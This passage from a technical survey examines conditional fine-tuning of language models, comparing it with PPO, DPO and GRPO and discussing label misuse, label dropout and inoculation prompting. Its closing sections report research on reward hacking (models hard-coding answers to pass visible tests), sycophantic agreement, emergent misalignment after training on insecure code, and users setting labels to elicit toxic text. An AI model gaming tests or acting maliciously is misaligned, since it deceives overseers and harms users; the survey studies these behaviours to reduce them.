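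| Repeated trained edits, choosing by score | 92% | 61% |

This works only if the same kind of edit helps at both ends of the range. Adding "very" to a positive sentence is such an edit, but there may be no small edit that makes a good proof better. The scorer also has to rank texts correctly outside its training range. In a protein task, Padmakumar and colleagues used a scorer whose predictions correlated with the true values at 0.82 inside that range and 0.34 outside it. Choosing outputs by score raised the success rate for a target outside the range only from 3.3% to 3.6%.

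Success also fell quickly as targets moved further beyond the training data. In a second protein task, the training data ended at a stability value of −4 (lower is more stable). The best version of the method reached −5 in 36% of attempts, −6 in 10% and −7 in 2%. These stability values come from a computer simulation, not laboratory measurements.

### How far outside the data is outside?

An earlier method, GENhance, seemed to produce positive reviews without training on any. Chan, Madani and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Extrapolation for Attribute-Enhanced Generation*, removed every positive review from a set of film reviews and fine-tuned a T5 model on the other 4,934. The model compresses a review into a vector, and training makes one coordinate of that vector larger for the more positive of two reviews. To improve a neutral review, GENhance raises this coordinate slightly and turns the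 vector back into text. It generated 25,000 candidates this way and kept the 1,000 it ranked highest.

A classifier judged 88% of these positive and 21% strongly positive. The baseline, an ordinary generator fine-tuned on the same neutral and negative reviews, with a separate model to pick the top 1,000, already reached 65% and 11%. The generator must therefore have been producing some positive reviews even though its fine-tuning data contained none, probably because T5's pretraining data included many. Adding 200 mildly positive reviews to the training data raised GENhance's share of strongly positive reviews to 50%.

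In blind comparisons, people found GENhance's reviews about as positive as real, mildly positive ones. They preferred GENhance's in 45% of cases and the real ones in 48%. The reviews also changed in ways other than sentiment. In one example, an "ambitious and moving but bleak film" became "ambitious and light-hearted", which is more positive but describes a different film. On Padmakumar and colleagues' task, GENhance passed targets outside the training range in 39% of cases.

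### Better chess than the training games

A model can also outperform its training examples without a quality label. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small transformers on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The input contained the moves and the result but no ratings. When the models nearly always played their most likely move, those trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

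The improvement comes from lowering the temperature, which usually means raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. Suppose that in one position 40% of players find the best move and the rest divide evenly among six blunders. A model that imitates these players perfectly plays the best move 40% of the time. Setting $\tau=0.5$ raises that share to 73%, and it approaches 100% as $\tau$ approaches zero. But if the other 60% of players all make the same blunder, $\tau=0.5$ lowers the share to 31%, and it approaches 0% as $\tau$ approaches zero.

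The best move therefore has to be the most common one even though many players miss it, so their mistakes must differ. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the 1500 dataset, which may explain why the model trained on it did not improve. They also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a perfect imitator sampling at the original temperature can never beat the best of its experts, because it averages over them. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

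This matters for tests of labels, because a model given the top label may beat its best training examples simply through a lower temperature. Comparisons should use the same temperature for both sides, but Dong and colleagues did not always do this. SteerLM used greedy decoding, while Guanaco 65B's answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

### Entanglement in the ratings

A model can follow a request for one attribute so closely that its answer gets worse in other ways. When Dong and colleagues asked SteerLM for a good way to spend a day, it gave a long list of activities at humor settings from 0 to 3. At 6 it added a joke to the list. At 9 it replied only "By spending it with you, of course!" The funniest training examples were probably short, which may be why the model dropped the advice at the highest setting.

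The HelpSteer2 ratings show how such links arise. Wang and colleagues published each attribute's average, spread and correlation with helpfulness, so we can use linear regression to estimate the other ratings of a response with the top helpfulness score of 4.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Average rating | Estimate at helpfulness 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.94 | 2.96 | 4.0 |
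| Coherence | 0.50 | 3.64 | 3.9 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 1.70 | 1.8 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 2.00 | 2.0 |

A model asked only for helpfulness 4 should therefore also write correct answers of ordinary length. Helpfulness and correctness are so closely linked that the difference between their ratings has a standard deviation of only 0.43 points. A response rated 4 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness would be about seven standard deviations from the average difference. A user might request that combination to get convincing wrong answers for a quiz, but the model will have had almost no training examples of it.

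The same table helps explain why Wang and colleagues requested 2 for verbosity and complexity, when the original HelpSteer project had used 4 for every attribute. They found that 2 gave better answers, which they attribute to HelpSteer2's responses being more complex and about three times as long (1,493 characters on average, against 497). A request for 2 also matches a typical very helpful response, while a verbosity of 4 is about 2.6 standard deviations above it. But 4 was already 2.4 standard deviations above in the original HelpSteer, so rarity alone does not explain the change. Extra length was also less useful in HelpSteer2, where the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.06, down from 0.26.

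These figures describe the rated responses. The SteerLM model was trained on other conversations, labelled by a reward model trained on these ratings, so the correlations in its training data may differ somewhat.

### Combinations missing from the data

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, tested models on combinations of attributes that were missing from their training data. For example, a model might train on positive reviews in the past tense and negative ones in the present, and then have to write a negative review in the past tense. The researchers used four collections of reviews with 8 to 40 combinations of attributes, and removed some combinations from training. The hardest version kept only enough combinations for every attribute to appear at least once.

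Each cell below gives the accuracy on seen combinations, then on unseen ones, averaged over the requested attributes. A text that matches one of two requested attributes therefore scores 50%.

| Method | One combination removed | Half removed | As many as possible removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control tokens, as in CTRL | 79% / 75% | 78% / 70% | 78% / 66% |
| Contrastive prefixes | 84% / 80% | 81% / 70% | 80% / 58% |
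| Distribution-Lens | 85% / 56% | 86% / 50% | 88% / 51% |
| Llama 2 with examples in the prompt | 63% / 41% | 63% / 42% | 63% / 43% |

Contrastive prefixes are learned vectors, one for each attribute, that training pushes apart. They beat control tokens on attribute combinations seen in training but fell further behind as the data became sparser. Distribution-Lens learns from data with one attribute at a time, then searches for text that fits all the attributes. It had the highest accuracy on seen combinations but lost about 30 points or more on unseen ones, so learning attributes separately evidently does not guarantee that they will combine.

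Control tokens held up best in the hardest version. An unseen combination still consists of familiar tokens, whereas a single token for the whole combination would have had no trained meaning. Accuracy still fell by 12 points on unseen combinations. Perplexity was 48 for both seen and unseen combinations, so a reader could not tell from the text's fluency that requested attributes were missing.

Zhong and colleagues also tried to train models to recombine attributes. Their method takes a trial training step on one batch, computes the loss on a second batch that recombines the first batch's attributes, and then updates the model using both losses. This improved accuracy on unseen combinations in 94% of cases, but by at most 3.6%, and it requires extra computation for every update.

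### Balancing and relabelling

If a link between attributes is an accident of the data, a developer can weaken it by giving more weight to the rare combinations. Suppose that of 1,000 answers, 450 are polite and correct, 450 are rude and wrong, 50 are polite and wrong, and 50 are rude and correct. A model trained on these answers and asked for a polite one will give a correct answer 90% of the time. Counting each of the 100 rare answers nine times makes the two attributes independent, but those 100 answers then carry half of the training weight. The effective sample size, by the usual formula $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, falls from 1,000 to 360.

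Balancing also removes links between attributes, including ones the user may want. After balancing, a request for politeness alone gives a correct answer only half the time, so the user has to request correctness as well. Weighting also cannot supply a combination that is missing from the training data.

Sampling and relabelling, as in SteerLM's bootstrapping, can add examples of a rare combination. If the model achieves the combination in 2% of attempts, collecting 1,000 examples takes about 50,000 graded responses. If the model never achieves it, the developer learns only that the request fails. SteerLM 2.0 also lowers the probability of responses that miss the request.

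### Amplifying the effect of the label

Guidance strengthens the label's effect during generation without changing the trained model. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (Peysakhovich and Berman, 2026) extends the method of Frans and colleagues from a yes/no label to any reward that depends on several attributes. The user supplies a reward function $r(c)$ that scores each combination of attributes $c$, and does not have to know which combination to request.

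The method first draws a set $S$ of labels from real examples and standardizes their rewards by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives $A(c)$. For every possible next token $v$, it then computes the score

$$\log\pi(v\mid y_{<t})+\frac{\gamma}{|S|}\sum_{c\in S}A(c)\,\big[\log\pi(v\mid c,y_{<t})-\log\pi(v\mid y_{<t})\big]$$

and turns the scores into probabilities as usual. The bracket is the difference that label $c$ makes to the token, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to amplify it. Labels with above-average rewards pull the model toward their tokens, and labels with below-average rewards push it away from theirs.

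For example, suppose there is one good label and one bad label, with standardized rewards of 1 and −1, and $\gamma=2$. A token has probability 0.2 without a label, 0.3 under the good label and 0.1 under the bad one. Its score rises by $\log(0.3/0.2)-\log(0.1/0.2)=\log 3$. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the token's new probability is 0.49, compared with 0.3 from simply requesting the good label.

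The formula approximates the effect of favoring tokens with a high expected reward. By Bayes' rule, the expected reward after choosing token $v$ is

$$\sum_c r(c)\,p(c\mid y_{<t})\,\frac{\pi(v\mid c,y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid y_{<t})}$$

Peysakhovich and Berman replace the ratio with its logarithm, which undervalues tokens that are useful under only a few labels. They also sample labels at their training-data frequencies, even when the text so far has ruled some out. To limit the resulting errors, they allow only tokens from the most likely 95% of the unlabelled distribution.

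The method was tested on molecules written as strings of characters, with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on about 10 billion tokens. Software labeled each molecule with 25 computed properties, and training randomly left out some or all of them so that the model could also work with partial labels. For requests taken from real molecules outside the training data, a single attempt matched more than 95% of the requested properties on average, so exact labels and abundant data can evidently produce very close agreement.

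For 24 reward functions, they compared guidance with reinforcement learning and with directly requesting the combination that was best in theory. In the table, 0 is the reward of the model without guidance, and 1 is the reward of that combination.

| Method | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance with 2 labels | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Guidance with 8 labels | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Guidance with 64 labels | 0.56 | 0.56 |
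| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 steps | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Direct request | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The direct request beat guidance with 64 labels on 20 of the 24 reward functions. On the other four, the requested combination was rare in the data. The worst case was a reward for drug-like molecules that dissolve poorly in fat. There the direct request scored −0.14, below the model with no request, and guidance scored 0.59. Guidance is therefore most useful when the user knows the desired trade-off but not which combinations are possible.

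Guidance with the labels in $S$ takes a lot of compute, because each token requires one pass through the model for every label and one without a label. The best result required 65 passes per token. The developer can move some of this computation into training by teaching the model to imitate guidance. Doing this with eight labels for 50 steps made later reinforcement learning much faster, though longer training on imitation eventually made the model diverge.

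Peysakhovich and Berman did not test language because, they say, most attributes in standard preference datasets are nearly independent or, like harmfulness, rarely vary, which leaves few real trade-offs to optimize. HelpSteer2 fits this description, since its only very strong correlation is between helpfulness and correctness, which users normally want together.

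## Comparisons with PPO and DPO

A developer who always wants the best available answer has little use for the lower label values and mainly needs to know whether requesting the top one gives better answers than PPO or DPO, which train for the best answer directly. Researchers have compared the methods several times since 2022, and the results are often so close that details of the experiment could determine which method scores higher.

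### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An ideal comparison would change only the training method. Six other things can affect the result:

- the model that training starts from
- the prompts
- the reward model that scores the responses
- the number of new responses sampled during training
- the effort spent on choosing settings
- how far the trained model moves from the base distribution

The number of new samples is the hardest to equalize, because DPO and the original SteerLM can learn from a fixed dataset, while PPO has to generate new samples during training. Researchers can give every method except PPO the same fixed data, to test how well each loss uses it. Or they can give every method, including PPO, the same computing budget, to test what results a developer can get from it.

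Tuning can make one method look better through luck alone. If ten settings are equally good and each measured score has a random error, the best of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. A researcher who picks the best of ten settings for a new method but runs PPO only once therefore gives the new method an advantage, unless the final test uses fresh prompts.

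A method can gain reward by moving further from the base distribution, so a careful comparison would measure reward at equal KL divergence from it. The experiments below report perplexity at most, which is a rough substitute because repetitive or bland text can have low perplexity even when the model is far from the base distribution.

### Quark against PPO on GPT-2

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large with Quark and with their own implementation of PPO, using the same rewards. They trained models to reduce toxicity and, in a separate task, to continue negative prompts positively and positive prompts negatively. For the sentiment task, they used the same classifier to provide the reward and to evaluate the results. They also tested the toxicity models on story prompts, which neither model had seen in training.

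| Test | PPO | Quark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average maximum toxicity, ordinary test prompts | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| Probability of a toxic continuation in 25, ordinary test prompts | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Average maximum toxicity, story prompts | 0.234 | 0.193 |
| Probability of a toxic continuation in 25, story prompts | 0.048 | 0.018 |
| Positive continuations of negative prompts | 43.1% | 46.6% |
| Negative continuations of positive prompts | 67.8% | 72.5% |

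Quark did better than PPO on every test, and its text had lower perplexity (12.5 against 14.3 on the ordinary toxicity prompts). With 10,000 of these prompts, the difference of 0.009 in toxicity probability has a standard error of about 0.003, so it is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts. It could still come from chance differences between training runs, which Lu and colleagues did not measure.

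Human raters noticed less of a difference between the methods. The table shows how often they preferred each method when comparing two continuations. In the remaining cases, they had no preference.

| Question | Quark | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less toxic, ordinary prompts | 12% | 12% |
| Less toxic, story prompts | 15% | 8% |
| More fluent, ordinary prompts | 28% | 18% |
| More positive | 16% | 6% |
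| More negative | 37% | 21% |

Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every alternative, but it tied with PPO on the ordinary prompts. Three raters judged each comparison, and there were about 100 comparisons per toxicity row and about 200 per sentiment row. If each comparison counts as one observation, the sentiment gaps are about three standard errors, while the gaps in fluency and in toxicity on story prompts are only about one and a half.

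Quark was probably tuned more than PPO. The Quark paper describes a search over the number of reward groups, the KL weight and the number of sampling rounds, but reports none for PPO. In later experiments by the same research group, which steered a large model with a small adapter, PPO produced slightly less toxic text than Quark. The safest conclusion is that Quark can match PPO on simple automatic rewards with small models.

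### Scores written as text, at 8 billion parameters

Quark samples new responses, as PPO does. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether conditional training could match PPO without sampling new responses. All the methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model and used the same reward model and 100,000 prompts.

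For conditional training, they scored the existing responses to these prompts, standardized the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrote each score as text before the response. At inference they requested a score of 5.0, although most training scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5. PPO used only the prompts, and the model generated its own responses during training.

Two further methods used the existing responses without labels. Filtering kept those with scores above 0. Reward-weighted regression kept them all and weighted each by $e^{R/5}$, where $R$ is its standardized score. GPT-4 rated the answers to 160 test prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

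| Method | Vicuna-bench | MT-bench | Average | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT (starting model) | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 | – |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional training | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 | 730 |

Conditional training and PPO performed equally well, and both beat the starting model. When people ranked the same answers, they also placed the two methods about equal at the top.

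The large lead over filtering and weighting is less informative, because both were set to select very weakly. With a divisor of 5, responses two standard deviations above and below the mean have weights of 1.49 and 0.67, so weighting is close to ordinary training on all the data, including responses from the preference data that people may have rejected. A filter at the mean removes only about half of the data. The conditional model, by contrast, was prompted for a score five standard deviations above the mean. A filter that kept only the top 5% would have been a stronger baseline.

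The judgments may also be unreliable. The published GPT-4 prompt puts the conditional model's answer before PPO's, and language-model judges can be sensitive to order. The human ranking was based on richness, clarity and friendliness, and deliberately excluded truthfulness. When asked how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute, the conditional model answered 200 million, while PPO answered 70 billion a day, or about 49 million a minute. GPT-4 gave the conditional model 9 and PPO 7, and praised the conditional model's answer for its detail.

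Conditional training needed 9% of PPO's GPU hours, but part of this gap comes from the software. Hu and colleagues ran PPO on 12 machines with eight GPUs each, in a system designed for much larger models, and used only one of the available ways to speed up generation. A better system would narrow the gap, though PPO would still have to generate responses and train a second network.

### SteerLM, PPO and DPO on Llama 3 70B

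The largest of these comparisons comes from the HelpSteer2 project. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B with each method and tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, TruthfulQA, AlpacaEval (mostly simple requests) and Arena Hard (more than half difficult coding problems). The range after each Arena Hard score is its 95% confidence interval.

| Method | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval (standard error) | Arena Hard |
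| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 (1.4) | 39.6 (37.3–42.0) |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 (1.4) | 41.8 (39.5–44.1) |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 (1.4) | 42.5 (40.4–44.9) |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 (1.4) | 39.9 (37.5–41.9) |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 (1.4) | 39.3 (36.7–41.7) |
| SteerLM 2.0, one round | 8.24 | 0.591 | 31.1 (1.4) | 38.8 (36.5–41.5) |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 (1.4) | 39.1 (36.9–41.5) |

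SteerLM 2.0 scores highest on MT-Bench, iterative DPO on TruthfulQA and Arena Hard, and PPO on AlpacaEval. However, all seven Arena Hard intervals overlap, as do the 95% intervals for AlpacaEval. Overlap does not rule out a real difference, and PPO's 4-point lead over iterative DPO on AlpacaEval may well be real, since it is about two standard errors. PPO leads plain SFT by only 0.3 points on AlpacaEval, and every other method scored below SFT.

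Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for MT-Bench or TruthfulQA. If individual MT-Bench scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average over 160 answers has a standard error of 0.16, about the size of SteerLM 2.0's lead over PPO. They also used MT-Bench to choose which saved version of a model to keep, so the reported MT-Bench scores are probably a little too high.

The methods also trained on different data:

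- DPO used 7,221 pairs of responses that people had rated.
- Iterative DPO continued from that model and sampled ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, or 200,000 in total.
- PPO sampled 128 responses at each of 64 steps, or 8,192 in total.
- SteerLM used 100,000 existing conversations, labelled by the reward model.
- SteerLM 2.0 continued from SteerLM and sampled 200,000 responses in each of its two rounds.

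SteerLM 2.0 therefore sampled almost 50 times as many new responses as PPO. One round of SteerLM 2.0 is most comparable to iterative DPO, because both used the same number of samples, the same source of prompts and the same reward model. SteerLM 2.0 scored higher on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and iterative DPO scored higher on the other two. Iterative DPO had also learned directly from human ratings, in which the more helpful response was usually the more accurate one, and this may explain its lead in factual accuracy.

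Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO did badly on TruthfulQA because few of its training prompts were multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses. They attribute SteerLM 2.0's result on MT-Bench to learning from ten similar responses at once, because small differences between the responses show which requirements a response missed. They tested neither explanation, and the second does not apply to the original SteerLM, which already scored above PPO.

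SteerLM 2.0, the researchers' own method, does not seem to have had the most tuning in this comparison. They report trying five learning rates and five KL weights for PPO, and four learning rates and two KL weights for DPO, but report no such search for SteerLM 2.0. They did adjust the requested complexity and verbosity until the SteerLM answers improved.

### ALT against PPO, DPO and SteerLM

Abadal Lloret and colleagues compared ALT, their version of Quark that uses phrases as labels, with PPO and DPO models trained by others. They took PPO's toxicity scores from the Quark paper and downloaded public models for the other tests.

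The ALT paper reports a 62% reduction in toxicity relative to PPO, from 0.218 to 0.082, but PPO's score came from the older version of the Perspective API. If the newer version had lowered PPO's score in the same proportion as Quark's, PPO would have scored about 0.165 and ALT's reduction would have been 50%. That is still a large advantage, though unlike PPO, ALT was also trained using the newer version.

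GPT-4 rated ALT's summaries level with PPO's, and ALT's were shorter, averaging 46 tokens against 68. Abadal Lloret and colleagues emphasize that ALT needed only about 20% as many training samples as PPO. That figure counts Reddit posts, of which ALT used 19,000 and PPO 116,000, and doesn't measure the amount of sampling. ALT generated 96 summaries per post, or nearly 2 million in total, and trained on about 200,000 of them.

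The dialogue experiment used Pythia-2.8B. After 20 rounds, ALT gave fewer harmful replies than the DPO model and was nearly as helpful. The test favored ALT, because GPT-3.5 judged both models and had also supplied ALT's training labels. The DPO model had learned from human preferences. On the other hand, more than 70% of the DPO model's replies reached the 256-token limit, compared with about 10% of ALT's.

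ALT also beat SteerLM in this experiment, but the result is not good evidence about SteerLM as its developers trained it, because the version tested differed greatly from the published method. Abadal Lloret and colleagues converted GPT-3.5's four phrases into strings such as "harmful:0,helpful:2" and trained in 20 rounds on the model's own samples, instead of mainly on existing responses. This version became less harmful mostly by being less helpful, and its perplexity grew very large. When asked for a shampoo prank to play on a sister, it replied several times that the sister was "not actually a person who is living in the world". ALT used the same procedure with phrases and stayed close to the SFT model, so the numeric labels may have contributed to the failure.

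### New samples and pushing down bad responses

Unlike conditional training on a fixed dataset, PPO trains a model on its own recent responses and explicitly lowers the probability of bad ones. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied these two features separately in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They did not test label conditioning, but they tested filtering and reward-weighted regression, which also only imitate their training examples.

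To see when new samples help, they trained models to write responses of particular lengths. In one task, shorter responses earned more reward, and the starting model rarely wrote very short ones. PPO improved faster when it collected new samples more often. In another task, the best length was the dataset's average, which the model already produced often, and how often PPO collected new samples hardly mattered. With Pythia-1.4B and a reward model of human preferences, fresher samples led to higher rewards for both reward-weighted regression and REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO.

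This fits the comparisons above. Without new samples, SteerLM did about as well as PPO on a dataset of mostly good answers. Quark had to make nontoxic text much more common on prompts that tend to provoke toxicity, and without new samples its output was considerably more toxic than PPO's.

Tajwar and colleagues also found that methods that directly lower the probability of bad responses generally outperform supervised methods on the same fixed data. A simple model, in which each response has one adjustable score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, shows why. A training step that makes a good response more likely lowers every other response's score in proportion to that response's current probability. The score of a bad response with a probability of 5% falls by only 0.05 units, and the decrease shrinks as the response becomes less likely. A DPO step on the same pair lowers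 the bad response's score by a full unit, before the overall scaling of the step. Conditional training trains on the bad response under a low label, so under the top label the response's score falls only by the smaller, indirect amount.

The benefit of training on worse-than-average responses varies by model. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) compares GRPO with a version trained only on better-than-average responses. On two Chinese-language mathematics tests, ignoring the worse responses lowered the average score of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 51.4 to 41.4. It made almost no difference to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (65.7 and 65.3) or a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model (30.1 and 30.3).

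Tajwar and colleagues conclude that supervised training on fixed data can be enough when the starting model is already likely to produce the best responses. When the model is unlikely to produce them, sampling new responses helps. Lowering the probability of bad responses helps most when the preference data also differ from what the model would write.

### One setting or many

A conditional model has to learn every label, including those the developer never intends to request. In Quark, only one training example in five has the token used at inference, whereas PPO and DPO train the model only for a single behavior. The examples with other labels are still useful if they teach the model about language or the task, and training Quark only on its best group made the text worse. However, a test that requests only the top label does not measure what the conditional model has learned to do with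 the others.

For a user who wants those settings, the fair comparison is with several PPO or DPO models, one for each setting, or with a method that combines them. SteerLM 2.0 is unusual because its two extra rounds trained only one combination of values, so the model tested on these benchmarks was optimized for a single behavior, much as a PPO model is.

### Memory and stability

PPO trains two networks, the language model and the value function, and also runs a fixed reference model and a reward model. In a common setup, a network in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimizer, and a network that only makes predictions needs 2. If each network has 8 billion parameters, PPO needs about 288 GB before counting the memory for the text. DPO, with one trained network and a fixed reference, needs 144 GB. Conditional training on data scored in advance needs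 128 GB.

Conditional training is much simpler than PPO but only slightly simpler than DPO, since both DPO and conditional training on fixed data avoid the complexity of sampling during training. An advantage over DPO is that conditional training can use individually scored responses, whereas DPO needs pairs of responses to the same prompt.

Hu and colleagues also argue that conditional training is more stable, since PPO can collapse under unsuitable settings. This is plausible for a single pass over fixed data, where the training target does not change. When the model trains on its own samples in rounds, errors can build up, as they probably did in Abadal Lloret and colleagues' version of SteerLM. The most stable form of conditional training therefore lacks the new samples that help most on difficult tasks.

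### GRPO and tasks with checkable answers

Since 2025 much of the research has moved to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and to GRPO, which drops the value function, one of PPO's four networks. Conditioned fine-tuning therefore has a smaller memory advantage over GRPO than over PPO. Labels are also less useful when answers are simply right or wrong, because conditioning on "right" has the same target as filtering out the wrong answers before training.

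Filtering is a strong competitor on these tasks. *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers works about as well as more complex reinforcement learning. A correctness label would be worth adding only if it improved on this simpler method.

Luo and colleagues ran the most direct test against GRPO. Their critique-conditioned model, which had 7 billion parameters, matched GRPO only after it began sampling new responses. The largest model in the comparisons with PPO and DPO was Llama 3 70B, from 2024. These results therefore do not show how the methods would rank on the much more capable models of 2026, or with the longer reinforcement learning runs that developers now use.

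## Behavior without the label, and misuse of the label

Conditional training keeps examples of undesired behavior in the data and teaches the model to reproduce that behavior whenever the input contains the matching label. The finished model's safety therefore depends on who can set the label and what the model does without one.

### Who can set the label

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that users can ask SteerLM for toxic or violent responses, and they defend this as useful. A game character may need to be rude, and red teams may need hostile text to probe systems for weaknesses. To limit misuse, they suggest giving users control over only some of the attributes, unless the users can show an acceptable need for the others. They would generally rather let developers set a model's values explicitly than impose values that developers cannot change.

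Such a limit requires an operator between the user and the model, such as a hosted service that writes `toxicity:0` into every label. A user might still imitate the label's format in a message, unless the label enters through a channel that user text cannot reach. The operator also has to restrict related attributes such as violence, because requesting them can produce toxicity too. Dong and colleagues published a 13-billion-parameter SteerLM, and anyone who runs it can write any label. The practical harm was probably small, since the larger version's toxicity setting had little effect.

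Lu and colleagues propose a stronger measure for Quark. Each reward token has its own row in the embedding table, so a developer can delete the rows for the most toxic groups before releasing the model. They propose this because the requested token correlates closely with the toxicity of the output, but they concede that deletion would not fully prevent toxic text. They also consider the added risk minimal, because malicious actors can already adapt a language model to their purposes. But adapting a model takes data and computation, which a malicious actor doesn't need if the label is still in place and can be used by adding one token.

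Deletion isn't possible for SteerLM's labels. They consist of ordinary words and digits, which the model needs for everything else it writes.

### Default behavior and label dropout

If every training example has a label, the training loss does not determine what the model does without one. The model might return to its pretrained behavior, or act as though some label were present. Deleting Quark's low-reward tokens doesn't determine this behavior either, since a user can still leave out the highest-reward token.

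Label dropout makes the default predictable. During training, the developer omits the label from a random share of the examples. For an unlabelled prompt, an ideal model then learns the average over all labels:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c)$$

Without a label, a model trained with perfect label dropout samples from the base distribution, so its default output is only as good as its training data. With such dropout, leaving out the Safe token in Xu and colleagues' Reddit model would raise the share of flagged replies from about 6% to about 16%, the rate for a model trained without tokens. Korbak and colleagues' experiment with 1% label dropout doesn't show how good such a default is, because they generated text with the good token.

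The developer can get a better default by choosing which examples lose their labels. Suppose 700 of 1,000 examples are safe and 300 are unsafe. Dropping 10% of the labels at random leaves about 70 safe and 30 unsafe examples unlabelled, so the default is unsafe 30% of the time. If the developer instead drops 100 labels, all of them from safe examples, an ideal model's default is always safe.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish half of the training data, the model never answered in Spanish without that system prompt. Labelling only the French half had the same effect on French.

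The other solution is to have the software insert a fixed default label whenever the user doesn't choose one. Dong and colleagues did this by hand when they evaluated SteerLM. A fixed label needs no change to training, but it protects only people who use the developer's software.

### Requesting a bad trait during training

In their main experiments, Tan and colleagues put the label on every example. Each example shows an undesired trait, the label is a plain instruction to display it, and the developer removes the instruction at inference. They call this inoculation prompting. Bayes' rule doesn't predict the result, because there are no unlabelled examples to learn a default from.

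The simplest test used mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 showed both traits on unrelated prompts. When the training included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish afterwards and still often wrote in capitals, although it learned the capitals less well than under ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not show this weaker learning of capitals.

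The more important application is to emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models also began to praise Nazis, lie and give dangerous medical advice in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect with three datasets: insecure code, answers that game a grading metric, and unpopular tastes in art and music. One system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the broad misalignment in all three cases. Without the prompt, the models still showed the narrow behaviors they were trained on, such as writing insecure code.

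Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same method and tested whether the model still learns the useful part of flawed data. In one experiment, they trained Qwen 2 7B only on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. When every training prompt included an instruction to write such programs, the model later produced more correct solutions and fewer hard-coded ones than when the instruction was left out. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before fine-tuning. They had similar success when the flaw was agreement with users' wrong answers, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, or toxic replies on Reddit.

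Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the bad response less surprising. Training pushes up the score of a token with probability $p$ in proportion to $1-p$. An instruction that raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9 reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.1, which puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string did not inoculate against misalignment, and neither did a prompt that mentioned writing code but not the flaws in it. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction produced the bad behavior before training and how well it inoculated. The two measures had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases.

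The fifth case is harder to explain this way. None of the instructions made the untrained Qwen 2 model hard-code its answers, yet they worked as inoculation. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that prompts for emergent misalignment often fail to produce the trait before training, perhaps because the model refuses. An instruction could make the bad response more likely but still too rare to appear in samples, and neither paper's elicitation test measures this.

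In the experiment on agreement with users' wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues found that the instruction was much less effective when it told the model to "respond" instead of "behave" as if the user were right. Preliminary experiments suggested that inoculation protects less as training gets longer. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more willing to behave badly when asked to.

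Anthropic has nevertheless used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026).

### Cues that bring the behavior back

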